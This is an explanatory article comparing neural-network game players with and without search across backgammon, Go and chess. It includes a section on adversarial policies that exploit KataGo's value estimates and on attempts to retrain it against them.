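Tesauro counts the program's own move as the first ply, so his one-ply player has no lookahead and his two-ply player also considers the opponent's reply. Version 1.0 lost 13 points in 51 games against leading human players. Version 2.0, which introduced two-ply search, lost 7 points in 38 games, and version 2.1 lost 1 point in 40 games.

These results cannot show what the search contributed, because version 2.0 had also trained on more games (800,000 against 300,000, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*) and the matches were short. Each game is won or lost by at least one point, so the average over 40 games has a standard error of about 0.16 points or more. The improvement from 0.25 points lost per game to 0.03 could therefore be mostly luck.

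Comparisons that keep the network fixed are more informative. *TDLeaf(lambda)* reports that LGammon, a program modelled on TD-Gammon, gained 0.25 points per game when it searched two plies instead of one. On 800 test positions, TD-Gammon's average loss per move fell 30%, from 0.0120 points at one ply to 0.00843 at two.

Three-ply search was still too slow for real-time play in 1995, but Tesauro expected it to remove many of the program's remaining errors in the endgame. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's leading players, also found the program weak in technical positions that a person could calculate, though he thought its judgement in complicated positions was far better than his own. If they were right, search would help mainly in the limited class of positions where the network was weak.

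### Rollouts for six players

Galperin (1994) proposed using parallel computers to run rollouts when choosing a move. A rollout follows one continuation at a time, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to its length, while the computation needed for a full search grows exponentially with depth. Tesauro and Galperin tested the idea in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996) on players ranging from one that moved at random to TD-Gammon.

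The program rolled out every legal move, with the base player choosing the moves for both sides. It needed about 10,000 games or more per move to detect a difference of 0.01 points. It saved time by dropping moves that were clearly worse than the leader or practically equal to it. One decision still required about a million moves by the base player, which took 5 to 10 seconds on 32 processors.

Three of the base players, Lin-1, Lin-2 and Lin-3, were networks that had no hidden units and had learned from expert play. Lin-2 was Lin-1 with random noise added to its evaluations, and Lin-3 had a few extra inputs about the danger of being hit. The two larger networks were too slow for complete rollouts, so the program stopped each rollout after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's value estimate for the position it had reached.

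Tesauro and Galperin graded the players on the 800 test positions. A player's loss is the average number of points it gives up per move compared with the best move. The reduction is the difference between the two losses.

| Base player | Loss without rollouts | Loss with rollouts | Reduction | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.330 | 0.131 | 0.199 | 2.5 |
| Lin-2 | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 0.0490 | 3.8 |
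| Lin-1 | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 0.0276 | 3.2 |
| Lin-3 | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 0.0216 | 3.9 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 0.0120 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 0.0102 | 6.6 |

The absolute reduction in loss shrinks in every row as the base player improves, from 0.199 points per move to 0.0102, but the proportional reduction mostly grows. Rollouts removed 60% of the random player's loss and 85% of TD-Gammon's, which was much smaller to begin with. In this table, better values therefore make search look less useful if the gain is measured in points, but more useful if it is measured as a ratio.

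Even a small reduction in loss can matter, because a reduction of 0.0102 points per move would add up to about a quarter of a point over a player's roughly 25 moves in a game. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move on these positions. The smallest reduction in the table therefore took TD-Gammon from about twice the best humans' loss to about a third of it.

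The evidence for the rising ratio is weaker than the evidence for the shrinking reduction. Tesauro and Galperin warn that TD-Gammon's ratio of 6.6 is suspect because its own rollouts supplied the grades. The last two rows also use a different kind of rollout. Tesauro and Galperin expected that more thorough rollouts for the simple networks would have brought their ratios close to 5, which would remove most of the trend. Lin-2 also has a higher ratio than the stronger Lin-1, perhaps because averaging over thousands of games cancels some of Lin-2's added noise.

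Tesauro and Galperin suggest that the trend could reflect the fast convergence of policy iteration, the property behind Bertsekas's Newton step. The 10-unit network's base loss is nearly half of Lin-3's. If the loss after rollouts were proportional to the square of the base loss, the ratio of base loss to loss after rollouts would nearly double between the two players, but it rose only from 3.9 to 4.8.

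The table doesn't show that computation during play matters more than training, though Bertsekas also cites TD-Gammon's improvement with rollouts as evidence that it does. Lin-1 with rollouts and TD-Gammon without them have almost the same loss, so better training reduced the loss about as much as a million simulated moves per decision. The random player with rollouts did worse than Lin-2 without them because its rollouts simulated random play by both sides.

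Full games gave a similar result. Against TD-Gammon without lookahead, Lin-1 lost 0.52 points per game on its own and 0.01 with rollouts, a tie within the margin of error. With rollouts, Lin-1 needed 5 seconds per move on 32 processors. TD-Gammon's network was at least 100 times slower than Lin-1's, but it evaluated each legal move only once, so Lin-1 with rollouts used up to about 8,000 times as much processor time per move. This comparison leaves out TD-Gammon's training time, which the time saved per move would offset only after many games.

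### How much depth adds in later programs

GNU Backgammon, a free program that also uses neural networks, numbers its search levels from zero, so its 0-ply player has no lookahead and its 2-ply player looks two turns beyond the candidate move. The manual page *Predefined settings* calls the 0-ply level "Expert" and the 2-ply level "World class". The four levels below Expert also have no lookahead, and the program weakens them by adding noise to the value estimates.

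Hauk had versions of a backgammon program with zero, one and two turns of lookahead play each other, with 18,000 games for each pairing. Their winning percentages were almost identical. The standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the result rules out a large advantage from lookahead but not a small one. Hauk, Buro and Schaeffer conclude in *\*-Minimax Performance in Backgammon* that programs with good evaluation functions can move their checkers well without deep search.

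GNU Backgammon's training helps explain the result. After self-play, its developers collected positions where the network chose a different move with two turns of lookahead than with none. They used rollouts to evaluate the best candidate moves, then trained the network on the results so that its evaluations without lookahead would resemble those of the deeper search. The network had therefore already learned from many of the positions where search would have changed its move.

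Lookahead makes the value estimates more accurate. The playing site Backgammon Galaxy compared GNU Backgammon's estimates with detailed rollouts by another program, eXtreme Gammon, on 1,721 positions. The average error fell from 0.085 points without lookahead to 0.052 with two turns and 0.043 with four. GNU Backgammon can still choose mostly the same moves if, as Tesauro argued, the errors are similar for all candidate moves.

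Shared errors matter more in decisions about the *doubling cube*. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or concede the current stake. The opponent compares the estimated value of playing on with a fixed loss, so an error in that estimate doesn't cancel.

This may explain an anomaly in two studies by Michael Depreli, summarised in *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* Depreli collected positions on which programs disagreed and used rollouts to calculate how many points each program lost through its errors. The table gives the totals.

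| Search | GNU Backgammon, moves | GNU Backgammon, doubling | eXtreme Gammon 1, all errors | eXtreme Gammon 2, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two turns of lookahead | 33.2 | 9.2 | 31.2 | 16.3 |
| Three turns | 29.3 | 17.8 | 21.8 | 12.0 |
| Four turns | 21.6 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 9.2 |
| Truncated rollouts (XGR+) | – | – | 13.3 | 6.6 |

The GNU Backgammon figures come from a 2010 study and the eXtreme Gammon figures come from a 2012 update with more accurate rollouts, so only figures from the same study are comparable.

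GNU Backgammon's moves improved with every extra turn of lookahead, but its doubling decisions became much worse at three turns. Maik Stiebler converted the combined totals into error rates of 1.101, 1.224 and 0.755 for two, three and four turns, apparently in thousandths of a point per decision. At three turns, most of the loss from doubling errors came from offering doubles too early and conceding when the program should have accepted a double. Both mistakes are consistent with an estimate that is too favourable to the player about to roll. Hauk found a related effect, in which GNU Backgammon's estimates shifted by about 0.03 points with one turn of lookahead and returned almost to their original level with two.

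The two versions of eXtreme Gammon show the same pattern as Tesauro and Galperin's results. Replacing two turns of lookahead with truncated rollouts reduced errors by 17.9 points in version 1 and by only 9.7 in the stronger version 2, but the proportional reductions were similar, at 57% and 60%. Version 2 may differ from version 1 in more than its value estimates, and the errors were measured using version 2's own rollouts.

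Recent networks have reduced the search needed to reach a given standard of play. In *PureTD*, Strehl (2026) used self-play to train a network that plays without lookahead, yet beats GNU Backgammon using one turn of lookahead and runs at least 3.5 times faster. Later in training, the target for each position was the average value after the best move for each of the 21 rolls, so the program did one turn of lookahead during training instead of during play. Training a version that also handles doubling took about 250 million games and around 70 hours on one workstation.

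Strehl still expects the strongest programs to combine a network with search, which limits how large the network can be. Raccoon, a much larger network trained to imitate GNU Backgammon's 2-ply search, beats GNU Backgammon by about 0.047 points per game when neither looks ahead, but it evaluates about 3,500 times fewer positions per second. Another recent program, Backgammon-NN, also learned to imitate the 2-ply search, using 22.5 million positions labelled by it, but without lookahead it still loses to that search by 0.113 points per game.

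## Go: playing strength with and without tree search

Neural networks can play Go at a professional level without search, but search still makes them far stronger. Players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling the last of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. The game involves no chance, but one stone can reverse the outcome of a fight that covers half the board.

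### AlphaGo Zero's two ratings

The best-known measurement of this difference comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero. The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, using 1,600 search simulations per move. In the tournament that produced the ratings below, every program had five seconds per move. At its training speed of 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, AlphaGo Zero could run roughly 20,000 in that time.

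| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 4 TPUs (Google's specialised processors) | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | not stated | 3,055 |

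Search added 2,130 points to the rating of the strongest Go program of 2017. Without search, its network was only 89 points behind AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 processors, and had an expected score of 0.37 against it. By then, Go programs hardly needed search to play at the level of 2015.

The searchless player chose whichever move the network gave the highest probability. The tournament did not include the other form of searchless play, which compares the values of all legal moves.

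In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same games and gave each five seconds of search. A more modern design reduced errors and added over 600 rating points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The merged network predicted moves slightly less accurately, but it played better because its value estimates were better and it ran faster. They tested these networks only with search, so the experiment can't show whether the gain from search grew or shrank.

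### How much a gap of 2,130 points means

According to the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind scores about one win in 211,000 games. (The formula in this paper has the same probable slip as the one in the AlphaZero paper, but the statement that a 200-point lead means winning 75% of games fits the usual version.)

Nobody can check such a figure by playing the games, so the rating depends on a chain of results against players of intermediate strength. Some of these results measure the gap between two players more precisely than others. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master predicts a score of 0.87, close to the 89 wins in 100 games it achieved in a separate match with longer thinking times. An earlier, smaller version beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but that result only rules out a small lead and sets no upper limit. A player 600 points ahead would win all 100 games about 4% of the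 time, and one 2,000 points ahead would almost always do so.

Games between related programs can also inflate the rating scale. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) had similar difficulty placing a copy of AlphaZero on a human rating scale. Its rating was 3,813, 3,419 or 3,174, depending on which older program they used as the reference. AlphaGo Zero with search would clearly win almost every game against its own network alone, but the rating gap could easily be several hundred points larger or smaller than 2,130.

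### What search works out on a Go board

Much of the gain probably comes from fights where one wrong move reverses the result. Suppose a black group and a white group have trapped each other, and each has six liberties that the other doesn't share. The players take turns filling each other's liberties, and whoever moves first captures the other group on the eleventh move. If that player wastes a move, the other side wins this *capturing race*. A network that misjudges the count by one liberty gets the outcome wrong. A search can play through the eleven moves and reach a position where one group has been captured.

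In a *ladder*, the attacker reduces a fleeing group to one liberty, the group extends to gain a second, and the attacker takes it away again. This repeats, and the stones zigzag diagonally across the board. The group dies if the stones reach the edge, but if they first meet a stone of the defender's colour, the group usually escapes and leaves the attacker with a long line of weak stones. A stone fifteen points away can therefore decide whether starting the ladder is a good move.

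Ladders suit search because each side has only one sensible move at each step. If the policy guides the search well, following a ladder for 40 moves means examining about 40 new positions, not a number that multiplies with every move. Ladders are harder for a network to judge in a single pass. Each layer of AlphaGo Zero's convolutional network combines a point with its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone has to travel across the board layer by layer. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early. KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu, gives its network a ready-made map of the stones that a ladder can capture.

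This explanation fits how Go works, but Silver and colleagues didn't measure how much of the 2,130 points came from fights.

### KataGo from one visit to thousands

KataGo trains much like AlphaZero, and its developers have published a long series of its networks. Its search budget is the number of *visits* per move, which correspond to simulations. With one visit, it evaluates only the current position and plays from the network alone.

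Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of KataGo's best well-tested network of 2022 on a scale where the top human had 3,845 points:

| Visits per move | Gain over one visit | Estimated rating | Comparable human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2,738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 325 | 3,063 | top 500 in the world |
| 512 | 1,762 | 4,500 | over 600 points above the best human |

The rating of 2,738 for KataGo's network assumes that another program, ELF OpenGo, was at least 400 points stronger than any human, since it had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The rating was then worked out from ELF OpenGo's through several comparisons and one extrapolation. To check the result, a slightly older network was tested without search on an online Go server, where it ranked at about the level of a top-100 European player.

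The gain from search did not visibly shrink as KataGo's networks improved. When Wang and colleagues plotted rating against the logarithm of visits, networks of very different strength gave lines of similar shape, one above another. Each doubling of visits does seem to add less at large budgets. Each doubling added about 240 points between 8 and 512 visits for the 2022 network, compared with about 150 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits in their extrapolation for an older network. These ratings come from games among KataGo's own networks, so they may overstate the gain against other opponents.

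If the lines keep the same shape, a better network needs fewer visits to reach a given strength. Doubling the visits adds 150 to 240 points, so a network that is 200 points stronger needs roughly half as many. But replacing a large search takes a great deal of training. The 2022 network, playing without search, won only 27 of 3,200 games against a network comparable to KataGo's best of 2019 that used 1,600 visits. KataGo had needed 513 GPU-days of training to overtake its open-source rivals in 2019, and by 2022 it had used more than 15,000.

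Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, wrote that nobody had yet developed a superhuman Go program without some form of MCTS. Later measurements are consistent with this. Without search, the 2022 network was about 1,100 points below the best human. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put KataGo's threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, compared with Wang and colleagues' earlier estimate of 128. They also trained a *vision transformer*, a different network design, which needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best humans. These measurements only cover networks up to May 2024, so they don't show whether a newer one can play at a superhuman level without search.

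KataGo needs only 64 visits for superhuman play, fewer than the 361 network passes it would take to evaluate every legal move on an empty board once. Much of the benefit of search in Go therefore comes from looking several moves ahead in a few promising lines, which the policy network selects.

### Attacks on KataGo's value estimates

Elo ratings reflect how a program performs against ordinary opponents and can miss rare positions in which its value estimates are badly wrong. To find such positions, Wang and colleagues trained attackers that played only against a fixed copy of KataGo. Each attacker ran its own search, usually with 600 visits, and used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers lose to human amateurs but beat KataGo by leading it into particular mistakes.

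One attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It steered the game towards positions where KataGo passed because its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. The attacker then passed too, and KataGo lost under the scoring rules.

The researchers next blocked this mistake by preventing KataGo from passing early, and trained a second attacker. This attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

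The table shows how often the attackers beat KataGo's 2022 network, without the ban on early passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 15% | – |
| 32 | about 0% | – |
| 4,096 | – | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | – | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | – | 72% |

A small search was enough to stop the passing attack, probably because the error is only two moves deep. If a simulation tries a pass and the opponent passes in reply, the game is over and the rules determine the true result. The comparison with the cyclic attacker is somewhat unfair to the passing attacker, however, because the passing attacker had trained only against KataGo without search, while the cyclic attacker had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits.

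Search helped KataGo much less against the cyclic attack than in ordinary play, where each doubling of visits added an estimated 150 Elo points. Going from 4,096 to ten million visits, about eleven doublings, lowered the attacker's win rate by the equivalent of about 460 Elo points, or some 40 per doubling. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so the attacker's true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. At that budget, one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

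Other programs share the weakness. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the cyclic attack from the game records and used it without computer help to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, each playing with 100,000 visits.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared error

The averaging in MCTS cancels errors only if some are too high and others too low, and in the cyclic positions they all err in the same direction. Suppose only one defensive move can save KataGo's ring, and its true chance of winning is 0.99 after that move and 0.02 after any other. If the network rates every resulting position at 0.99, the average after a losing move is still 0.99, however many leaves the search adds.

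TD-Gammon's shared errors did little harm because they affected all candidate moves alike. In the Go example, the errors affect only the losing moves, so the estimates give the program no reason to choose the defensive move, even though it is by far the best.

The search can correct the choice only by reaching positions where the capture has happened or is close enough for the network to detect. With three plausible moves in each position, 4,096 visits would cover a complete tree between seven and eight moves deep, and ten million would cover one between fourteen and fifteen. MCTS searches promising lines more deeply, but it uses the same network to choose them. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, it probably also gives low probabilities to the moves that threaten or protect it.

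### Retraining and renewed attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game against the retrained networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further and found a new version of the attack that worked. Tseng and colleagues later tested stronger defences. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and KataGo learned to beat that attacker. To test another, they attacked the vision transformer.

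| Network under attack | Attack | Network's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| | same attacker | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Retrained KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
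| | cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids this. This attack also becomes much less effective as KataGo's visits increase.

More search consistently made the retrained networks harder to beat and increased the compute needed to train attackers. A low win rate for one attacker is still weak evidence that a network has been repaired. After nine rounds, the new attacker won 4% of its games against the network at 4,096 visits, but a different attacker won 42% even when the same network used sixteen times as much search. That second attacker took about a quarter as much compute to train as the network.

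During the nine rounds of retraining, search helped much more once training had partly corrected the network. With 16 or more visits, each retrained network usually beat the attacker it had just trained against, but it remained vulnerable at the lowest visit counts. When the network recognises the danger in some of the positions a few moves ahead, search can pass correct values back from those positions.

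Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network might use local patterns to determine whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail for large rings. The vision transformer lacks the built-in focus on neighbouring points, yet the cyclic attack beat it too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play training is the cause. Training game results would expose the error if rings formed and were captured often enough. But in self-play both sides use the same network, so neither is likely to attack a group that the network rates as safe. The searches during training also rely on that network and can miss the same captures.

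## Chess: networks that play without search

Chess allows a direct test of whether a network can replace search, because researchers can use a strong engine to label as many positions as they need. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to reproduce Stockfish 16's evaluations, then tested them without search. The best network played better than AlphaZero's network alone, but worse than AlphaZero with even a small search.

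### Labelling 15 billion moves

Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games played by people on Lichess. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the player's chance of winning. The resulting public dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion action values. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days to produce it.

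Stockfish expresses its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues used a standard formula from Lichess to convert a score of c centipawns into a chance of winning:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%.

The networks are *transformers*, a design in which each part of the input can draw directly on every other part. They have 9 million, 136 million or 270 million parameters. Memorization alone cannot explain how well they play, since almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. In a test set of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.3% of the starting positions occur in the training data.

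### Three training targets

Ruoss and colleagues compared three things a network could learn from Stockfish, each of which leads to a different way of choosing a move.

An *action-value* network receives a position and a legal move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate for that move. The player runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. A *state-value* network receives only a position. The player runs it on the position each legal move would produce and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest value. In *behavioural cloning*, the network learns only which move Stockfish rated highest. It returns a probability for every move in a single pass, and the player picks the most probable one.

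Both kinds of value network treat prediction as classification. They divide the range of win percentages, from 0% to 100%, into 128 equal bins and give each bin a probability. The player uses the average of the bins, weighted by those probabilities.

In a comparison of small networks trained on one million games, the action-value player was 235 Elo points stronger than the state-value player and 492 points stronger than the behavioural-cloning player. However, each position provides about 30 action values and only one state value. When all three networks learned from the same number of examples, the two value players were about equally strong, and both were about 250 points stronger than the behavioural-cloning player. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that behavioural cloning did worse because its labels don't show how good the other moves were.

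Improving the labels by giving Stockfish ten times as long for each one barely changed a small network's accuracy on puzzles, which was 83.3% compared with 84.0%. The network was probably limited by its size or the amount of data, since Stockfish was already far stronger than it was.

### Ratings with and without search

The larger action-value networks then played a tournament against AlphaZero, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Each pair of players played 400 games. A player solved a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution.

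| Player | Search | Elo rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9M parameters | none | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136M | none | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270M | none | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy | none | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values | none | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy | none | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, values | none | 2,418 | 95.9% |
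| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms for each legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s for each position | 2,935 | 100% |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value player and 440 to Leela's, a difference of only 38 points, even though Leela's network was 426 points stronger. Each rating has a margin of error of 16 to 20 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the 38-point difference is about 36, so the gain from search may hardly have changed.

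Search added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela when the searchless player used the policy instead of the values. That drop of 127 points is well outside the margin of error. Whether the gain from search shrank noticeably therefore depends on whether the searchless baseline uses the policy or the values.

The amount of search needed to reach a given standard of play fell sharply in both cases. AlphaZero reached a rating of 2,470 with 400 simulations per move, and Leela's value player came within 52 points of that without search.

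In this set-up, the 440 points Leela gained from search took no extra time. Leela took 116 milliseconds per move with 400 simulations and 117 milliseconds when it compared the values of all legal moves. The comparison was slow because the program evaluated the moves one after another, and evaluating them together would make it faster.

The 270M transformer remained 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its labels. Going from 9M to 136M parameters added 234 points, but doubling that to 270M added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger networks would close the gap or some other change is needed.

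### Comparing different programs

Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs in the table differ in much more than their use of search. AlphaZero and Leela learned from self-play, whereas the transformers learned from Stockfish's labels. The transformers also receive only the current position as input, without the earlier moves that the other programs receive. Conclusions about the effect of network size are safer, because the three transformers share the same data and training method.

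The 400 simulations are also far fewer than AlphaZero used in its 2017 match against Stockfish, so the table shows only the gain from a brief search.

Ratings for the same network can also change between versions of a tournament. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) lists AlphaZero's searchless ratings, taken from Ruoss and colleagues, as 1,620 for the policy and 1,853 for the values. The current figures are 157 and 139 points higher, although both versions set the scale by fixing the 270M transformer's rating at 2,299. Differences of a few dozen points between separate tournaments therefore mean little.

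### Humans and bots

On Lichess, the 270M transformer earned a blitz rating of 2,895 in games against humans, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference.

The network's lower rating against bots than against people may have three causes. People on Lichess rarely play bots, so ratings in the two groups can drift apart. People also tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while bots play on, which gives the network more chances to spoil a won game. Finally, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, and other programs are better than people at exploiting them.

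The third explanation matters most for the value of search. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that a single tactical blunder per game explained most of the losses to bots. They also described an aggressive style, with sacrifices that set difficult problems for the opponent even when unsound. This style works well against people with little time to think, but a program that searches can calculate the refutation.

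Ruoss and colleagues describe a rating of 2,895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that term in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in long games. The network's rating against bots better indicates what it still lacks, though that rating is high compared with those of programs not built for chess. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, reached 1,755 against bots.

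### Won positions without progress

The transformers sometimes fail to win a position that they correctly rate as won. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score in centipawns, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such moves as a 100% chance of winning. By their formula, the highest of the 128 bins also contains every advantage of more than about 13 pawns, so many moves in an overwhelming position have practically the same value.

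In one game, the 9M network could force mate in three moves with one check or in five with another. Both checks belonged in the top bin, and the network played the slower one. It keeps no record of a plan between turns, so it could start a different one on the next move. A search avoids this by finding the mate and following the shortest line.

Discounting would also separate the two moves. With γ = 0.99, a win two moves later would be worth about 2% less, so a greedy player would choose the faster mate. Without discounting, a player with exact values would still win eventually if those values took earlier positions into account. Because chess games that go too long without progress end in a draw, a move that allowed such a draw would be worth less than 100%.

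The transformers fall short of this ideal because they cannot detect repeated positions and because their estimates contain errors. Each unnecessary move gives these errors another chance to cause a serious mistake. If the chance of a serious mistake were 1% per move, the chance of making at least one over 20 unnecessary moves would be about 18%.

Ruoss and colleagues added two corrections. The program treats a move that would repeat a position for the third time as a draw. If the network rates its five best moves above 99% and Stockfish agrees, Stockfish chooses among them, so the player relies on a search engine to finish these games.

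The learned values also depend heavily on familiar positions. In Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, the 9M network's rating against bots fell from 2,054 to 1,539. The rules for moving the pieces are almost the same, so a search would need little adjustment, but the network had learned from positions reached from the usual setup.

### Leela's Chessformer

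Developers of Leela made a network that plays better without search by designing it around the chessboard. Their *Chessformer* is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input. Distant squares can be closely related in chess, since a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner. Transformers for text and images usually assume that nearby parts of the input are more closely related, but the Chessformer learns relations between squares that match how the pieces move.

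The developers trained the Chessformer on a fixed collection of Leela's self-play games, which were generated with a search of 600 positions per move. The network learned to predict what share of the search went to each move. It is therefore another amortised policy, although it learned from Leela's own search instead of from Stockfish.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version in which the relations between squares change with the position. The table compares it with the 2024 version, Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, and an older convolutional network that Leela used in tournaments.

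| Network, without search | Choice of move | Elo rating | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270M parameters | values | 2,299 | 427 billion |
| Leela, convolutional, 195M | policy | 2,096 | 12.5 billion |
| | values | 2,168 | 249 billion |
| Chessformer 2024, 243M | policy | 2,347 | 12.8 billion |
| | values | 2,385 | 256 billion |
| Chessformer 2026, 191M | policy | 2,374 | 7.6 billion |
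| | values | 2,466 | 152 billion |

The 2026 policy is stronger than the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues and needs about 1/56 of the computation. Most of this saving comes from reading the move from the policy in one pass instead of evaluating every legal move. When the 2026 network chooses moves by its value estimates, its rating is 2,466, about the same as the 2,470 AlphaZero reached with 400 simulations in the earlier tournament. The ratings are this close partly by luck, since comparisons between tournaments are uncertain, but seven years earlier no network had come near that level without search.

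The convolutional network in this table is weaker than the Leela network that Ruoss and colleagues tested, which reached 2,418 using its value estimates. They also described that network as convolutional, but it was probably an early transformer, because it has the same name, width and number of layers as a Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues identify as one.

Leela's network may look ahead internally even without a separate search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines this.

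### The better network with search, and the effect of draws

Monroe and colleagues also played the 2026 Chessformer against the convolutional network with Leela's full search. They ran 2,000 games at each of three time limits, giving each player roughly 8, 16 or 32 seconds for the whole game plus a small increment. The last column shows the rating difference implied by the wins and losses alone.

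| Time per game | Chessformer's wins | Draws | Losses | Elo advantage | Advantage without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 846 | 931 | 223 | 112 | 232 |
| 16 s | 806 | 1,008 | 186 | 111 | 255 |
| 32 s | 779 | 1,031 | 190 | 105 | 245 |

Without search, the Chessformer was 278 points ahead of the convolutional network when both used their policies, and 298 points ahead when both used their values. With search, its lead was only 105 to 112 points. The Chessformer therefore gained roughly 170 to 190 points less from search than the convolutional network did. At first glance, this is much stronger evidence than the comparison between AlphaZero and Leela that better networks gain less from search.

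Draws make the result harder to interpret. Suppose one player wins four games for every game it loses. With no draws, it scores 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points. If half the games are draws, it scores 65% and leads by 108 points. If 90% are draws, it leads by 21 points. Strong players draw more often, so the same improvement in a network produces a smaller Elo difference once both sides search.

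About half of the games with search ended in draws, even though Monroe and colleagues used unbalanced openings, which produce fewer draws. Ignoring the draws raises the Chessformer's advantage to between 232 and 255 points, close to its lead without search. This comparison is not quite fair either, because the searchless games must have included an unknown number of draws. Still, draws could explain much of the apparent reduction in the gain from search.

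Draws also explain why the Chessformer's Elo advantage slipped from 112 to 105 points as the time limit quadrupled. The share of draws rose from 47% at the shortest limit to 52% at the longest, while the Chessformer's ratio of wins to losses rose from 3.8 to 4.1. The smaller Elo advantage therefore doesn't show that a longer search slowly makes up for a worse network.

### Fine-tuning a network for play without search

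A network trained to imitate a search may not be the best network for playing without one. Leela's policy learns how often the search tried each move, including moves that the search tried and rejected. It also learns from positions reached by a player that searches, but when the network plays without search, its weaker moves lead to different positions. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both problems by further training a released Chessformer in games against itself, with no tree search at any stage.

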